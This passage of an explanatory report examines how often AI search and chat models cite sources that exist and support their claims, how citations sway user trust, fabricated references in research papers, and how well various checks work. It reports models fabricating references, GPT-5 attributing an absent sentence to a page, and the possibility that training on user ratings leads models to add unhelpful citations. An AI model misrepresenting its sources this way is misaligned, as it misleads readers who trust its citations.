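Amani and colleagues then split the answers into single claims and checked each against the pages the search had returned. Depending on the system, the citation directly after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. A page cited elsewhere in the answer supported some of the other claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only from pages the model had found but never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of the pages.

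A claim may well be true even if the page linked beside it does not support it. In the ChatGPT conversations, claims supported by their own citation scored 3.47 for factual accuracy, and claims supported only by uncited pages scored almost as high, at 3.33. Claims with no support anywhere scored 2.84. A reader who sees only the finished answer cannot easily tell claims supported by uncited pages from claims with no support, because the answer does not show the uncited pages.

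### The chance that a citation is good

A citation is useful if the source exists, the citation identifies it correctly, and the source supports the claim. The chance that all three are true is a product:

chance of a good citation = existence × identification × support

Existence is the share of citations whose source exists. Identification is the share of those citations that describe the source correctly, and support is the share of correctly described sources that back the claim. Identification and support must each be measured on the citations that passed the previous step, so it would be wrong to multiply an existence rate from one study by a support rate from another.

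In an invented example, a smaller and a larger model each answer 100 questions and give one citation per answer.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 |
| Source exists | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Citation identifies it correctly | 72 of 80 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Source supports the claim | 54 of 72 (75%) | 54 of 81 (67%) |
| Good citations | 54% | 54% |

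The larger model answers 20 more questions correctly and names more real sources, but its citations are no better overall because fewer of the real sources support the claim.

A model can give better answers without raising any of the three shares. It can know a fact without remembering any work that states it, and with search, the share of cited sources that exist may already be close to 100% for every model size. Identifying a source correctly depends on details such as author lists, which models often get wrong even for real papers. Supporting a claim requires matching it to a passage, and a model that answers from memory may attach a page that only covers the same topic.

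A reader learns less from finding that a source exists when the model invents fewer sources. In the example, a citation from either model has a 54% chance of being good before any check. Once the reader finds that the source exists, the chance rises to 67.5% for the smaller model (54 of 80) but only to 60% for the larger one (54 of 90).

### Whether citations make people trust an answer

In experiments, citations have made people trust an answer more, even when the citations were bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The nine questions covered topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Randomly chosen participants saw answers with reference links. The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same whether or not the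 links were valid, and it was larger among people with less education.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were unrelated, and five citations raised trust no more than one did.

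Random links earned less trust than relevant ones, whereas Li and Aral found no difference between valid and invalid links. This is possibly because participants could see a link's address by pointing at it, and an address from someone else's question would often look out of place, while an invented one can look plausible.

Most people don't check the sources a model gives. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations of 193 out of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users were the most likely to check, but even they pointed at about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

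People who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer, but this may be because checking revealed problems or because they checked answers they already doubted. *PaperTrail* (2026) offers better evidence because the same 26 people used two versions of a tool for questions about research papers. They trusted the model less when using the version that showed the evidence for each claim separately. They did not rely on its answers significantly less, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate change.

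If people reward the presence of citations more than their quality, a developer can learn little from user ratings about whether a larger model cites better. Training on such ratings could even lead models to add unhelpful citations.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Some references that nobody checks end up in research papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They estimated that in 2025, 146,932 fabricated references would enter the four collections they studied if the trends up to August continued until the end of the year.

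The researchers searched for each title in large catalogues and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, for example because of a formatting error, so they used the failure rate before the release of ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was:

- 0.21% of references in biology preprints
- 0.27% in biomedical journal articles
- 0.39% in preprints in mathematics, physics and computer science
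- 1.91% in social science preprints

This method estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones. It also assumes that nothing else raised the failure rate. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more of these references, with a correlation of 0.44, which supports that assumption.

Most of the papers with fabricated references contained only a few among many real ones, which makes the fabricated ones harder to spot. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to the mathematics, physics and computer science preprint server got past its moderators. When biology preprints with untraceable references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

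Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of the rise levelling off, even though models improved and gained web search during this period. The number of fabricated references in print depends on how often models fabricate them, how many people use models, and how carefully those people check. That number can therefore grow even as models improve.

The audit counted only titles that do not exist. It could not detect real papers cited for claims they do not make, which the researchers consider the more common problem.

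A separate audit, *GhostCite* (2026), checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 (about 0.1%) as potential problems. This figure is not directly comparable with the estimates by Zhao and colleagues because it covers papers from as early as 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and some flagged citations may contain ordinary mistakes.

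### How well different checks work

The table compares four ways to check a reference. The first three rows use figures from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, in which Naser tested ten models without web search. The last row uses figures from *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), which tested models as checkers of legal citations.

| Check | Measured result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
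| Three or more models give the same reference | 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those from only one model | Real but obscure works, and whether the source supports the claim |
| One model repeats the reference in at least two of three attempts | 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those given once | False references that the model repeats, and whether the source supports the claim |
| Database lookup | All 75 sampled matches were real, but so were 8 of 75 failures | Works missing from the databases, and whether the source supports the claim |
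| A second model reads the cited page | Caught 93–100% of wrong cases but only 37–83% of wrong pages | Many pages on the right topic that do not support the claim |

A reference is more likely to be real when several models give it, because different models may reproduce the same real reference but rarely produce the same fake one. The share of real references was 87.4% when two models agreed, 91.8% with three and 97% with five or more. Models from one family agree more often, perhaps because they share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the titles from GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini overlapped by 0.54, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for most pairs.

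The real benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the figures may include papers that Naser had the models choose from the same supplied lists. The figures for repetition could have the same problem.

**Repetition within one model.** Asking the same question three times requires only one model, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Both filters also favor famous works. A reader who wants less-cited papers, which larger models recall better than smaller ones do, would therefore discard some of the most useful references.

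Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one reference that passed the database check and one that failed, both from a model left out of its training data, it identified the failed one about 83% of the time on average. Failed references listed fewer authors, and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of those that passed. The classifier did much worse on some models (67% for Kimi K2.5), so it is better for deciding which references to check first than for replacing a database lookup.

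A failed database search does not prove that a reference is fabricated. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the first search failed to match 4.9% of references, mostly because the source was not an academic work or the program had misread the title. A successful search is also becoming weaker evidence that a reference is real, because fabricated references now appear in Google Scholar when published papers cite them. The audit accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would have missed any fabrication that had already spread.

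For web pages, the equivalent is to test whether the link works. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-testing tool and told them to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, but most of those in a sample either worked or blocked automated visitors.

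Model size may matter more for using a link-checking tool than for giving working links without one. In a preliminary test, 7.5% of the links from the much smaller GPT-5 nano were still dead after it used the tool. It kept giving links that the tool had already rejected.

Asking a second model whether a reference is valid works badly. In *GhostCite*, models were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. A model does better when it can read the source. Verma gave each model a paragraph from a court opinion or a legal brief, along with the text of the cited page or document. Some citations were original, and in others Verma had substituted a different case or changed only the page number, which gave text from the right case but the wrong page.

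Wrong pages were hard to catch because they usually dealt with the same dispute. In one example, a quotation about reading statements in context pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and attributed to it a sentence it did not contain.

Verma concludes that larger models improve unpredictably, but one of the main comparisons is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which belong to different generations. Five other pairs in the results come closer to a comparison of size, although the developers do not publish the sizes. The score in the last two columns is the share of wrong pages caught minus the share of valid citations wrongly flagged, so a model that guessed at random would score about zero.

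| Smaller, larger model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Valid citations flagged, opinions | Score, opinions | Score, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 59.5%, 60.6% | 43.7%, 34.9% | 16, 26 | 20, 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 42.0%, 38.4% | 20.0%, 11.2% | 22, 27 | 40, 35 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 43.6%, 55.5% | 9.8%, 11.6% | 34, 44 | 45, 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 44.3%, 36.5% | 7.7%, 4.1% | 37, 32 | 46, 49 |
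| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 59.2%, 58.3% | 11.9%, 11.9% | 47, 46 | 63, 66 |

The larger model scored higher on both kinds of document in only two of the five pairs. Some larger models mainly flagged fewer citations, whether wrong or valid. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, caught fewer wrong pages than Sonnet 4.6 but also flagged fewer valid citations. Small differences in score mean little, because legal analysts agreed with the test's own labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

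An imperfect checker can still help. In the invented example above, 81 of the larger model's citations correctly identified a real source, but 27 of those sources did not support the claim and 54 did. A checker with GPT-5's error rates on court opinions would flag about 15 of the 27 bad citations and about 6 of the 54 good ones. About 60 citations would remain, about 48 of them good, so the share of good citations would rise from 67% to about 80%.

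Telling the models to check the specific page and any quoted words raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-5 caught in court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised the share of valid citations that it flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%. For direct quotations, an ordinary text search would have exposed 92% of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, because the quoted words were not on the page. A paraphrased claim has no exact words to search for, so the reader has to read the page.
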